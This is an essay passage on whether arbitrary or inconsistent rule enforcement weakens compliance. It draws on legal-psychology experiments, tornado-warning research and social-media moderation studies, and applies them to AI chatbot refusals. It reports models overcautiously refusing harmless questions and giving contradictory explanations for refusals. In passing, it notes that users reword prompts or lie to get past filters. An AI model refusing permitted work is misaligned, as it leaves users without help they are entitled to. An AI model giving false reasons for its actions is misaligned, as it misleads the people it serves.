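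### How an even-handed rule can look biased

OpenAI offers a moderation tool that flags violence, sexual content and other risky material. When Dai and colleagues ran the Wikipedia pages in their study through it, it flagged pages on topics censored in China more often than pages in any other category. The tool was applying a crude rule about violence, which affected some politically sensitive subjects more than others. About four in five of its flags were for violence, which is common in histories of persecution. It also flagged police dramas and an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Someone who saw only the results for topics censored in China might suspect that OpenAI was protecting the Chinese government.

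GPT-4.1 refused pages about American politicians most often, and Biden more than Trump. Long biographies could produce this seemingly partisan pattern without any political preference, since GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as a reason in nearly 70% of its refusals across all subjects. But this explanation isn't fully convincing, because GPT-4.1 refused one page as too long yet successfully repeated a longer one on more than 380 occasions.

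A rule against putting people in danger can cause the same problem. Criticising the king is far riskier in Thailand than in Britain, so a model following such a rule would refuse to write protest flyers about the Thai king more often. The rulers who punish their critics most severely would then get the most protection. Several models' refusals cited risks to individuals. But the requests came from Australia, where criticising a foreign king is legal, so safety was a poor reason to refuse them, even if it was the real one.

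The models' explanations added to the inconsistency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said that it couldn't criticise any political leader, although it wrote all five flyers about Trump. The Oversight Board warns that such statements aren't reliable accounts of why a model refused. A user who doesn't know this and notices the contradiction will probably think that the company has a secret rule or that the chatbot is lying.

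Some officials already suspect hidden motives. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy about AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls that premise speculative but considers the board's findings evidence of a real problem.

Audits can test the suspicion that companies train models to favour their own countries. If they did, American and Chinese models should lean in opposite directions. Martorell and colleagues tested 12 models from each country and found no such split. Both groups were slightly more willing to help take power from the American side than from the Chinese side.

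## Whether one bad rule weakens obedience to others

Few people doubt that a bad filter tempts users to get around it. People disagree about whether it also makes users more willing to break unrelated rules.

Lawyers have long made similar claims about the law. People used to say that Prohibition brought the whole American legal system into disrepute, and in 1975 the legal scholar Lawrence Friedman asked how far such disillusion spreads. The law professor Janice Nadler found no earlier experiments on the question, so she ran three and reported them in *Flouting the Law* (2005).

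### Unjust laws and everyday offences

The 98 undergraduates in Nadler's first experiment thought they were taking part in two separate studies. In the first study, they read six newspaper stories and rated the quality of the journalism. Three stories, on subjects such as NASA and oil drilling, were the same for everyone. The other three described laws on seizing property, taxing the middle class and searching tenants' homes without a warrant, and each came in two versions. For example, one version of the story about searches stressed the need to evict drug dealers, while the other stressed tenants' privacy.

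A different experimenter then came in with a new consent form and asked the students how likely they were to commit each of eight offences, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The offences included speeding, copying software illegally and eating something in a grocery shop without paying.

Students who had read the unfavourable stories about laws said they were more likely to break the law than students in the other group. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to medium. A randomly chosen student from the first group would score higher than one from the second about 61% of the time. With only 98 students, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate.

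Among the individual offences, only software copying differed clearly between the groups, though illegal parking, eating the snack and taking office supplies came close. Not paying tax was the only offence with an obvious link to the stories and the only one that showed no apparent difference. Most of the students were about 18 and had probably never filed a tax return.

The students do not seem to have guessed what Nadler was testing, since none of them suspected that the two parts were connected. But every student read about the law, so the unfavourable stories may have made students more willing to break the law, or the favourable ones may have made them less willing. The first seems more likely, because students in a pilot test rated even the favourable versions only about 5 out of 9 for justice.

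The main weakness is that students only estimated how likely they were to break a law, such as a 40% chance of taking office supplies. They also gave these estimates within an hour of reading the stories.

### A jury and a stolen shopping cart

In Nadler's other two experiments, people had to make a decision. First, 228 undergraduates watched a television report about David Cash, who walked away after seeing his friend restrain a seven-year-old girl in a casino toilet. The friend murdered her. The students then read a made-up ending in which Cash either spent a year in prison or went unpunished.

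The same students acted as jurors in what they thought was another study. A homeless man had stolen a shopping cart to hold his belongings. He had two earlier felony convictions, so a guilty verdict meant life in prison without parole. The facts were undisputed and the judge told the jurors to apply the law whatever they felt about it, so anyone who chose "not guilty" was disobeying the judge.

The ending of the Cash story made almost no difference. Among students who read that he went free, 43% acquitted the homeless man, compared with 41% of those who read that he went to prison. Nadler then separated the results by sex. Women acquitted more often after reading that Cash went free (46% against 32%), but men did so less often (38% against 57%). She had not predicted this, and patterns that researchers find by splitting a sample after a null result are often due to chance.

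She repeated the experiment online with 149 adults, including a group that never read about Cash. The results fitted her theory better:

| What people read about David Cash | Acquitted the homeless man |
|---|---|
| He went unpunished | 39% |
| Nothing | 24% |
| He went to prison | 16% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant, and men and women now behaved alike. But neither row's verdicts differed significantly from those of people who had read nothing. So a just ending may have made people more obedient, an unjust one less obedient, or both.

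It is also unclear whether an acquittal shows disrespect for the law. Nadler notes that these jurors were apparently trying to do justice and had nothing to gain. They may also have been comparing the two cases. Life in prison for taking a shopping cart looks even more absurd to a juror who has just read about someone who let a murder happen and went free, and the juror could acquit for that reason without losing any respect for the law.

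Nadler cautioned that injustice certainly doesn't increase lawbreaking "for all people, in all circumstances, at all times", and she couldn't rule out that the stories had merely put people in a bad mood.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

Christopher Slobogin and Lauren Brinkley-Rubinstein used Nadler's questionnaire about everyday offences in three of the studies in *Putting Desert in Its Place*. In the first, 530 people estimated the maximum sentence in their area for each of 17 crimes and said what it should be. The gap between the two answers measured their dissatisfaction with the law.

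Dissatisfied people were slightly more willing to break the law. The correlation was 0.1 in one half of the sample, which could easily be chance, and 0.22 in the other. Even the larger correlation means that dissatisfaction accounts for about 5% of the variation in willingness. Since this was a survey, it can't show that dissatisfaction made people more willing to break the law.

The other two studies were experiments. The researchers told 236 people about six crimes and the sentences that supposedly followed. One group read about sentences close to what ordinary people had chosen in an earlier study. Two other groups read about sentences that were much too harsh or too lenient, such as ten years for stealing a T-shirt. All three groups then rated their own likelihood of offending about the same, with average scores between 20 and 21.5 out of 100.

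Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein wondered whether the sentences had been unjust enough, so they repeated the experiment with 289 people and raised the penalty for the T-shirt to 20 years. People who read about fair sentences scored 21.2 on willingness to offend, while the two groups that read about unjust ones scored 19.5 and 17.6. These differences weren't statistically significant, but they ran in the opposite direction to Nadler's. In the group with the lowest score, the people who disagreed most with the sentences were the least willing to offend. The researchers suggest that these people may have been frightened, since a government that imprisons someone for 20 years over a T-shirt might also punish speeding harshly.

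These experiments were not exact repeats of Nadler's, because Nadler's students read about laws and these participants read about sentences. The experiments were still large enough to be informative. If the true effect were as big as Nadler's, the first would have had about a 73% chance of detecting it and the second about 81%, so the chance of both missing it would have been about 5%.

Some experiments behind the moral credibility theory found that injustice lowers people's willingness to cooperate with the law. But according to *Putting Desert in Its Place*, participants in those experiments read about seven extreme cases at once, including an eight-year sentence for importing seafood in plastic containers instead of cardboard. Even then, they rated their willingness to cooperate only about one point lower on a nine-point scale than people who read about fairer sentences.

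A chatbot's refusal to discuss bleach is a much smaller injustice than a 20-year sentence for stealing a T-shirt. If that sentence doesn't make people more willing to speed, a few silly refusals probably won't either. But refusals happen to the user herself, and may happen every week.

### Missing pens and lucky coins

Two later experiments recorded people's behavior. Mullen and Nadler (2008), in *Moral spillovers*, gave students an article about a doctor on trial for performing an illegal late-term abortion. Some read that the jury convicted him and others that it acquitted him. The article also described either a fair or an unfair trial. In the unfair version, the court had filled the jury with opponents of abortion and the judge stopped the doctor from making a closing statement.

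Each student borrowed a pen to fill in the questionnaires. The researchers had marked the pens with invisible ink so they could work out afterwards which ones were missing. The table shows how many students took their pens.

| Students | After a conviction | After an acquittal |
|---|---|---|
| Strong moral conviction in favour of legal abortion | 25% | 0% |
| No strong moral conviction | 4% | 15% |

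Students with strong convictions took more pens when the verdict offended them, as Mullen and Nadler had predicted. The fairness of the trial made no significant difference, which fits poorly with Tyler's theory. Students who said the verdict made them angrier did not take significantly more pens either.

These percentages come from very few students. The published statistics imply that the 25% was three students out of 12, and that only 11 students in the whole experiment took a pen. If one or two of them did so absent-mindedly, the result would look very different without them.

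If the finding is right, most silly refusals probably won't have this effect. Students without a strong moral conviction took fewer pens after a guilty verdict. Hardly anyone has a deep moral conviction about whether a chatbot should explain what protein is. The effect would be more likely in someone like the drugs worker who believes that withholding facts about overdoses leads to deaths.

In the second experiment, Mullen and Nadler asked 108 adults to write about one of three things: someone else's immoral act, a time they got angry over a frustrating task, or a typical Tuesday. They then tossed a coin in private and reported the result. Participants who reported tails could earn up to $2 extra in a quiz, so they had a reason to lie.

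Tails was reported by 76% of those who had written about an immoral act, 63% of those who had written about frustration and 60% of those who had written about Tuesday. Only the first figure was significantly above the 50% that honest reports should produce on average. But to show that thinking about immorality leads to cheating, the researchers needed to compare the groups with each other. With about 25 people in the first group, the gap between 76% and 60% could easily be chance.

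This experiment also involved no unjust authority, since people only remembered that someone had behaved badly. Mullen and Nadler accept that this memory alone may explain the effect, because a reminder that others break moral rules can make breaking them seem normal.

### How rule-breaking spreads

Goerg, Himmler and König (2024), in *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, studied that possibility directly. In their first experiment, each player saw a die on a screen. The rule was to report its number truthfully, but players were paid whatever number they reported, in euros. Another 278 people, the observers, each saw how one earlier player had behaved and then did their own task.

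Some observers did the same dice task. Others had to say which side of a screen had more dots, although the wrong answer often paid better. The rest guided a figure past a row of red traffic lights and lost money for every second they waited. A separate group of people rated the traffic light rule as the least similar to the dice rule.

| Observer's task | Broke the rule after seeing an honest player | Broke the rule after seeing a cheat |
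|---|---|---|
| Dice | 64% | 84% |
| Dots | 52% | 72% |
| Traffic lights | 55% | 61% |

Seeing someone cheat at dice increased cheating at both dice and dots by roughly 20 percentage points each. The rise for the traffic lights was small enough to be due to chance. Bad behaviour therefore spread to a similar rule but not clearly to a dissimilar one.

In a second experiment, observers played the dice game themselves before reaching the traffic lights, and seeing someone cheat did affect their behaviour at the lights. Of those who had seen a cheat, 67% cheated at dice, compared with 40% of the others. They also went through 79% of red lights, compared with 61% for the others. When the computer allowed observers to report only the correct number on the die, the difference at the lights disappeared, and both groups went through 71% of them. Goerg and colleagues conclude that people who have already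 broken one rule themselves are more likely to break a distant one.

They also tested the idea at work by hiring 99 people to catalogue books for a university library. Before starting, about half of them spent 25 minutes collecting information from texts about celebrities accused of evading tax. The others either catalogued books or read biographies of the same celebrities with the tax details removed. Everyone then worked unsupervised for two and a half hours beside a box of 20 pens.

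Among people who read newspaper articles about tax evasion, 32% stole at least one pen, compared with 4% of those who only catalogued books. With the biographies, 25% stole a pen when the tax details were included, and nobody did when they were left out. All four groups catalogued about the same number of books. People in a separate survey had judged stealing at work to be more like tax evasion than slacking is, so the pattern matches the laboratory results.

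This is the strongest evidence that bad behaviour in one area can lead to bad behaviour in another. It involved real theft, and the effect appeared in two separate comparisons. But these workers read only about people breaking a reasonable rule, not an unreasonable one.

An arbitrary AI rule could still set off the same process indirectly. If a filter blocks harmless questions, more people have a reason to get around it, and some of them will post their methods online. Users who see those posts may become more willing to break the rule, and then perhaps similar rules. Such a filter also gives honest people their first experience of evading a safeguard. In the second experiment, that kind of experience was what spread rule-breaking to a distant task.

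This argument has a gap, because a biologist who rewords a wrongly blocked question may feel that she has corrected the machine's mistake and done nothing wrong. Lying about her job to get an answer would be more like cheating at dice. The experiments did not measure how similar people find rewording a prompt, lying on an application for wider access and hiding AI use from an employer, so we can't infer from the results how far rule-breaking would spread among AI rules.

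### Injustice is different from inconsistency

None of these experiments varied how consistently an authority applied its rules. The laws in Nadler's stories seemed unjust no matter how evenly the government enforced them. Cash's escape from punishment was unjust too, but the students weren't comparing him with others who had gone to prison for the same thing.

An experiment on inconsistency could use the same method. Participants would read about ten people convicted of the same theft. In one version, all ten would get six months in prison, while in the other, five would get a year and five would go free. The average sentence would be the same, so any difference in participants' willingness to break other laws would have to come from the unequal sentences.

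The result of such an experiment is hard to predict. Inconsistent sentences might anger people more than uniformly harsh ones, because nobody can defend the inconsistency. But an inconsistent system gives the right result some of the time, and readers may blame individual judges instead of the law. AI users might likewise blame an inconsistent refusal on a glitch, which would protect the company's reputation for fairness but not for competence.

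The studies also covered only short periods. People usually answered within about an hour of reading about the injustice, and the library workers had at most a few hours. Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein concluded that any effect on respect for the law weakens as the injustice fades from people's minds. Among AI users, the effect could instead grow, because each new refusal reminds them of the last one.

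### Warnings that people stop believing

Bad rules can also weaken obedience to good ones without anyone feeling wronged. If a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, the people in the house soon stop checking because they have learned that there is usually no fire.

Tornado warnings are a serious version of this problem. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas where different shares of earlier warnings had been false alarms. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, they found that a false-alarm ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

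The effect is large, and casualties are a far more serious outcome than a stolen pen. But Simmons and Sutter had no record of who took shelter, so they inferred from the casualties that people had ignored the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis missed.

Later research found less reason to worry. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). The actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether residents said they took protective action. Residents judged that share poorly and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they acted on warnings.

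The two findings could both be true, since one concerns deaths and the other concerns what people say they do. The survey suggests that false alarms don't always make people complacent. People have to notice the false alarms first, and even then they may heed the next warning because ignoring a real one could kill them.

AI users are more likely to notice a false alarm than people who receive tornado warnings. Someone in a warning area may never find out whether a tornado touched down ten miles away, but a student whose question about protein triggers a safeguard knows at once that the alarm was false. She also risks little by ignoring it and asking another chatbot.

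AI refusals have a further disadvantage as warnings, which is that users see the mistakes and almost none of the successes. Everybody in town can see that a tornado warning was right when the tornado arrives, but other users never hear about it when a chatbot stops a poisoner. Refusals may therefore look even less reliable than they are, though most of them do affect innocent people because dangerous requests are so rare.

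A calculation shows how this kind of learning could work. Suppose a hobbyist starts out trusting an AI's refusals as if she had seen ten and nine had concerned real dangers. The AI then refuses ten of her questions about cleaning products, all of which she knows are harmless. By her count, nine of the 20 refusals were justified, so her trust has fallen from 90% to 45%.

If she judges all the chatbot's refusals together, she'll also doubt it when it refuses to help her grow a dangerous microbe, but if she judges refusals about household chemicals separately, she'll still trust it about microbes. How far her distrust spreads therefore depends partly on whether the refusals look alike. If the chatbot gives the same vague apology for bleach and for anthrax, she'll find it harder to tell the two refusals apart.

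Inconsistency matters directly here, unlike in the experiments on injustice. If the chatbot refuses a question and then answers it a minute later, the user learns that the refusal was very weak evidence of danger. A consistent refusal may still be mistaken, but it could reflect a real judgment about the question.

### The effort of following rules

Research on computer security suggests that one rule could also weaken obedience to others by using up the effort people are willing to put into compliance. *The Compliance Budget* (2008), by Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham, drew on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of a rule against what they thought it achieved. The paper concluded that this willingness is limited, and that once people have exhausted it, they become more likely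 to ignore rules or work around them.

On this account, a pointless rule makes people less likely to follow useful ones because it uses up their effort. An office worker who has to change her password every month and unlock her screen every five minutes may have no patience left when the company asks her to encrypt a file, even if she agrees that encryption is sensible and has no grudge against the security department.

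The same could happen with AI. A biologist who spends half an hour a day rewording blocked questions may not bother to apply for wider access, or may fill in the application carelessly. The effect depends on how much work the refusals cause. A completely arbitrary refusal that delays her by ten seconds would use up little of her patience, but a slow identity check could use up a lot even if it were perfectly consistent.

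Seventeen interviews can suggest that people have a limited budget for complying with rules, but they don't show how big the budget is, how quickly it recovers or whether a chatbot's rules and an employer's rules use up the same one. The idea is most plausible in a workplace, where the same person has to follow many rules from the same organisation every day. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a week to plan meals encounters too few of its rules to use up much of the budget.

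### What the two explanations predict for AI

The two main explanations, distrust and discounting, lead to different expectations about AI. If people react to injustice, as Nadler thought, bad refusals should make them think less of the company and less likely to follow any of its rules. If people learn from false alarms, they should discount that kind of warning, whoever gives it.

Suppose a chatbot has refused a user's harmless questions about household chemicals for several months. The table shows what the simplest form of each explanation predicts.

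| What happens next | If she distrusts the company | If she discounts the warning |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses another question about chemicals | She takes it less seriously | She takes it less seriously |
| The chatbot warns her about mixing two medicines | She takes it less seriously | Little changes |
| Another company's chatbot refuses a question about chemicals | Little changes | She takes it less seriously |
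| The company bans her, and she could open a second account | She is more likely to do it | Little changes |
| The company makes its refusals more polite but no less frequent | She regains some respect | Little changes |

The first row shows why everyday observation can't settle the matter. Users might ignore a chatbot's refusals about chemicals for either reason, and a survey that finds them annoyed won't show which.

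Distrust and discounting will sometimes mix. Someone who receives many false alarms may decide that the company is careless and then doubt its other rules. She might also blame AI companies in general and distrust the next chatbot she uses. But the two explanations call for different remedies. A company facing distrust could apologise, give reasons and let people appeal. Only a better record would reduce discounting, since courtesy does not make the alarms more accurate.

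The explanations also differ over which sound rules are at risk. Everyone knows that nerve agents kill people, so discounting refusals as evidence of danger shouldn't change a user's view of that rule. Distrust could change it, if she came to resent all the company's prohibitions. Discounting is more dangerous where the user can't judge the risk herself, as with an unfamiliar microbe.

The evidence that a bad rule weakens obedience to similar rules is better than the evidence that it weakens obedience to unrelated ones. Two larger experiments did not reproduce Nadler's finding that injustice weakens obedience to unrelated laws. Goerg and colleagues found that rule-breaking spread easily to a similar task, but spread to a dissimilar one only after people had themselves cheated. The tornado research has mixed results, but it concerns how people respond to the same kind of warning. A company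 that refuses too many chemistry questions should therefore expect users to ignore its chemistry refusals well before they disregard its ban on malware.

Researchers could test whether one bad rule weakens obedience to others by giving people a chatbot for a month. For half of them, it would wrongly refuse some harmless questions about household chemicals. Everyone would then get an accurate warning about a medicine from the same chatbot and an accurate warning about a chemical from a different one. If the people who had been wrongly refused ignored the medicine warning, their distrust would have spread to other topics. If they ignored only the chemical warning, they would have stopped believing chemical warnings but still trusted the company behind the first chatbot.

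## What inconsistent moderation did on online platforms

Social media companies have enforced rules on the public for much longer than AI companies have, often with similar tools. Facebook, for example, uses classifiers to score comments and hides or deletes those that score too high. Researchers have asked users what they thought of such decisions and tracked whether those users later broke more rules or fewer.

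### How users explained removals

When a platform doesn't explain a decision, people come up with their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories. *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (West, 2018) collected such theories from 519 users who had experienced moderation. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) notes that many of these users were confused and frustrated, and thought the system seemed designed to make those feelings worse. *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?* (Suzor, West and colleagues, 2019) analysed 380 survey responses from moderated users, who often couldn't tell what content had triggered the decision.

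Some users suspect platforms of shadowbanning them, meaning hiding their posts without telling them. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2024) found that people who suspected this tested one another's accounts and compared the results. Those who believed they had been shadowbanned were often frustrated and thought worse of the platform. They could have been wrong, since a post may get no replies simply because it didn't interest anyone. But a platform that sometimes hides posts secretly can't easily persuade people that it didn't hide theirs.

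*Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed survey. It studied Reddit, where volunteer moderators run each community. The researchers sampled recent posts, waited three hours, and wrote to users whose posts moderators had removed. They received 907 usable replies. About 60% of respondents disagreed that the removal was fair, and 24% agreed.

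Most respondents also described the experience in their own words. Of these, 37% said they didn't know why their post was removed, 29% called the moderation unjust, and 18% accepted the removal as appropriate. Some had seen similar posts stay up and couldn't understand why moderators had removed theirs. Others insisted they had followed every rule. Four in ten respondents hadn't noticed the removal until the researchers told them.

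These shares probably overstate the discontent, because only 8.2% of the people contacted replied, and those with a grievance had more reason to reply. Jhaver and colleagues also didn't check whether the removals were correct, so their figures measure perceived arbitrariness. Some of the angriest respondents may have broken a sensible rule.

People who received an explanation thought the removal was fairer, and whether they believed a person or a bot had written the explanation made no significant difference. People who found the rules clear also thought the removal was fairer, but those who said they had read the rules before posting thought it was less fair. The regression results show a clear negative link between reading the rules and perceived fairness, although the paper's abstract states the opposite and Katsaros and colleagues repeat the abstract's version.

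That result makes sense if people who study the rules expect moderators to follow them. Someone who never read the rules can assume she broke one, but someone who checked each of them before posting will feel cheated. An AI company that publishes its restrictions in careful detail may annoy its most conscientious users if its classifiers enforce different ones.

### Whether explanations reduced later violations

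An explanation can make a removal seem fairer without changing what the user does next. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), a separate study by Jhaver and two colleagues, looked at behaviour across 32 million Reddit posts. It found that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed.

A newer analysis by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu covered about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) reports that users tended to break fewer rules after moderators removed one of their posts, and that the association was stronger when moderators had explained the removal or pointed to the guidelines. Users also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

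Neither study assigned explanations at random, so the explanations may not have caused the improvement. Moderators might explain when a user seems sincere and say nothing to a troll who would have kept breaking the rules anyway. Communities that explain their decisions may also be friendlier in other ways. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as how long someone has used the site, but not for a moderator's impression of whether a user is sincere.

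*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated pattern in 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. Longer explanations and direct personal appeals worked in routine cases but could backfire when the violation was serious. Users also complied more and were less likely to censor themselves after a bot intervened than after a human moderator did. People may resent a machine's judgment less than a person's, or bots may handle simpler violations, such as a missing tag in a title, which are easy to avoid next time. This study was observational too, so it can't separate these explanations.

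J. Nathan Matias added a notice to randomly chosen discussions in r/science, a large Reddit community, so that any effects could be attributed to the notice rather than to selection. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* describes this kind of notice, which welcomes newcomers, states the rules and identifies who enforces them. The paper reports that discussions with the notice were 70% more likely to attract comments from new users. Katsaros and colleagues report that the notice also made newcomers more likely to follow the rules.

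Rules don't have to put off people who know them in advance. A newcomer who can see that r/science bans jokes can write a serious comment instead of a joke that moderators will remove. But the experiment changed what people knew about the rules, not how consistently moderators enforced them.

Messages about good behaviour don't always work either. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) showed 4,081 people an imitation newsfeed and tested seven kinds of message, including reminders of social norms and appeals to empathy. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Matias's notice may have done better because it gave people specific information about a place they had just entered and mentioned that somebody was enforcing the rules.

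### What happened on either side of a threshold

Facebook can't easily run an experiment that leaves random threats online. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) instead uses the way Facebook's classifier works. The classifier scores each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hides comments that score above one threshold. If a comment scores above a higher threshold, Facebook deletes it and warns the commenter.

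Comments that score just above the deletion threshold are almost the same as those just below it, and the people who wrote them are presumably similar too. If the people whose comments were deleted behave differently from the others afterwards, the deletion is the most likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

The threshold didn't decide every case, because a user's report could lead to the deletion of a low-scoring comment and other systems could leave a high-scoring one up. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later violations at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and lowers later violations by 0.06 per user. If deletion explains the whole fall, each deletion prevented 0.12 violations on average.

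That is about what they found for people with no recent violations. People whose comments fell just below the threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week, and having a comment deleted reduced this by about 0.12, or half. The reduction in violations lasted for at least four weeks. People also commented less at first, but that difference was no longer significant after three weeks, so violations didn't stay lower simply because people had stopped using Facebook.

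This is good evidence that automated enforcement can make people follow a rule more closely, and it counts against the view that arbitrary enforcement always backfires. The method works only because Facebook treated nearly identical comments differently. For people whose comments scored just above the deletion threshold, the deletion was close to a matter of luck, yet it still improved their behaviour on average.

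However, she almost certainly didn't know that. She saw a warning about her hostile comment and had no way to see that someone else's very similar comment had been left up. The study shows that inconsistency doesn't have to damage compliance when users can't see it, but a chatbot user who gets both an answer and a refusal to the same question within a minute does see it.

The outcome also counts only the violations that Facebook's systems caught. A user who learned to phrase a threat so that the classifier missed it would look reformed. This may be a minor worry for a social network, but it is a serious one for an AI company, because that user may have found a jailbreak.

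Hiding a comment had no significant effect on the commenter. Facebook sends a warning when it deletes a comment, but platforms usually hide comments without telling anyone, so commenters who don't know they were penalized can't learn from it. Hiding might have had a larger effect at a different threshold.

Hiding offensive content doesn't seem to change users' behaviour much either. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the first, the filter reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%, because it didn't act until somebody had reported a comment. In the second, the platform scored posts as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial changed how often people visited the site or how much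 offensive content they posted.

This is weaker support for hidden safeguards than a company might think. The 50,000 people who had nearly all the offensive posts removed from their feeds carried on as usual, but they hadn't asked to see those posts. A biologist who secretly gets a worse answer is missing help she asked for.

### Fair treatment and repeat violations

Tyler also tested his theory of fair procedure on social media. He and Katsaros worked with Twitter to survey 10,487 people who had recently broken its rules, then compared their answers with records of their violations over the next 90 days. People who felt more fairly treated broke fewer rules during that time, after controlling for their violations in the previous six months.

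The link was real but very weak, with a standardised coefficient of −0.05. Even much higher perceived fairness went with only slightly fewer later violations. The finding is a correlation, so Nagin and Telep's objection to police surveys applies here too, though controlling for past violations partly answers it.

Survey respondents' overall sense of fairness depended more on factors such as openness, respect and a chance to speak than on whether they agreed with the decision, which gives some support to the view that people care about more than the result. But someone furious about losing a tweet may rate the whole process poorly, as the readers of Skitka and Houston's trial reports did.

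Tyler's group also ran an experiment on Facebook. After removing a post, the platform sent some users, chosen at random, a message about its rules and the fairness of its procedures. Those users were less likely to break the rules again than those who got no message. The experiment gives much better evidence of causation than the Twitter survey, but it doesn't show whether the message worked by making people feel fairly treated or by telling them what the rules were.

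On Twitter, one in ten rule-breakers didn't know that the platform had rules, and nearly a third thought their tweet was appropriate. Only 1.6% said they had wanted to harm someone. If most violations are misunderstandings, a clear explanation could prevent many of them even if it changed nobody's opinion of the company.

Better procedures don't always seem fairer to users. *AppealMod* (2023) summarises a study in which Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues compared ways of appealing against a moderation decision. People who had space to explain themselves used it to defend their behaviour, add context or question the policy. But the researchers found no differences in how fair people thought the appeal processes were.

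The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued appeals highly, but they were choosing between hypothetical systems. Someone who has already lost a post may value an appeal form less, particularly if nobody seems to read it. *AppealMod* mentions users who described appealing as "speaking into a void". A single study that finds no difference could also have missed a small one. Even so, an AI company shouldn't assume that an appeal button will make its refusals look less arbitrary.

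### Why equal rules can produce unequal penalties

As with OpenAI's moderation tool, applying one rule to everyone can look like bias. On X, formerly Twitter, users can propose a Community Note that adds context to a misleading post, and the system looks for agreement among people with different views before counting the post as misleading. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that users had flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Republicans weren't meaningfully overrepresented on the site, so the number of Republican users doesn't explain the gap.

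A platform that removed every flagged post, whoever wrote it, would take down 23 Republican posts for every 10 Democratic ones. A Republican who saw only those totals would have an obvious reason to complain. But to make the totals equal, the platform would have to treat similar posts differently, either by leaving up some misleading posts because Republicans wrote them or by taking down accurate ones because Democrats did.

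The totals don't prove that the flags are fair either, because users choose which posts to check and may check one party's posts more closely. But the totals show that people can't detect bias by counting penalties, and that a company can't answer an accusation based on such counts by enforcing its rules more consistently.

### Meta's retreat

All these studies examined how users responded while the platform kept its rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, eventually changed both its rules and its enforcement. The National News Desk reported that after Donald Trump won the November 2024 election but before he took office, Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that the company's error rates were too high and that it penalised too many people unfairly. On 7 January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a broad retreat in which Meta would use its automated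 systems mainly to find serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and rely more on users to report milder ones.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten content removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The company was removing millions of pieces of content a day that month, so this could mean hundreds of thousands of mistaken removals daily.

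Meta said it turned off the automated systems that made too many errors and began requiring more certainty before removing anything. By the end of March it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) later put the reduction at more than 75%.

Social Media Today pointed out that a company that removes less will automatically make fewer mistakes. Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). A platform that goes from 100 removals with 15 mistakes to 50 removals with 7.5 has halved its mistakes without becoming more accurate. But halving removals can't by itself cut mistakes by 75%, so if removals fell by about half overall, the share that were wrong must have roughly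 halved too.

The worldwide figures are less impressive. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global measure, and about one removal in ten was still wrong. By mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). An error rate of 8% or 9% is only slightly below the bottom of the range Meta gave for December 2024, though the two estimates may not cover the same kinds of removal.

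Meta calls this measure precision. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff re-examine a sample of removed content and work out what share of it broke the rules. This leaves out a lot of what users mean by arbitrary, because it doesn't count rule-breaking posts that stay up. If a platform removes 300 of 1,000 posts that break a rule, along with 30 harmless posts, its precision is 91%, but 70% of the rule-breaking posts are still up. Anyone whose post was among the 300 could truthfully complain that plenty of similar posts remain.

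### Whether the retreat made people behave worse

Meta's own figures show little change at first. Between the end of 2024 and March 2025, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people viewed on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported a much more alarming result in June 2026. It used AI models to sort nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress, and found that abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before the change to 78,000 in the six months after (ASIS International, 2026).

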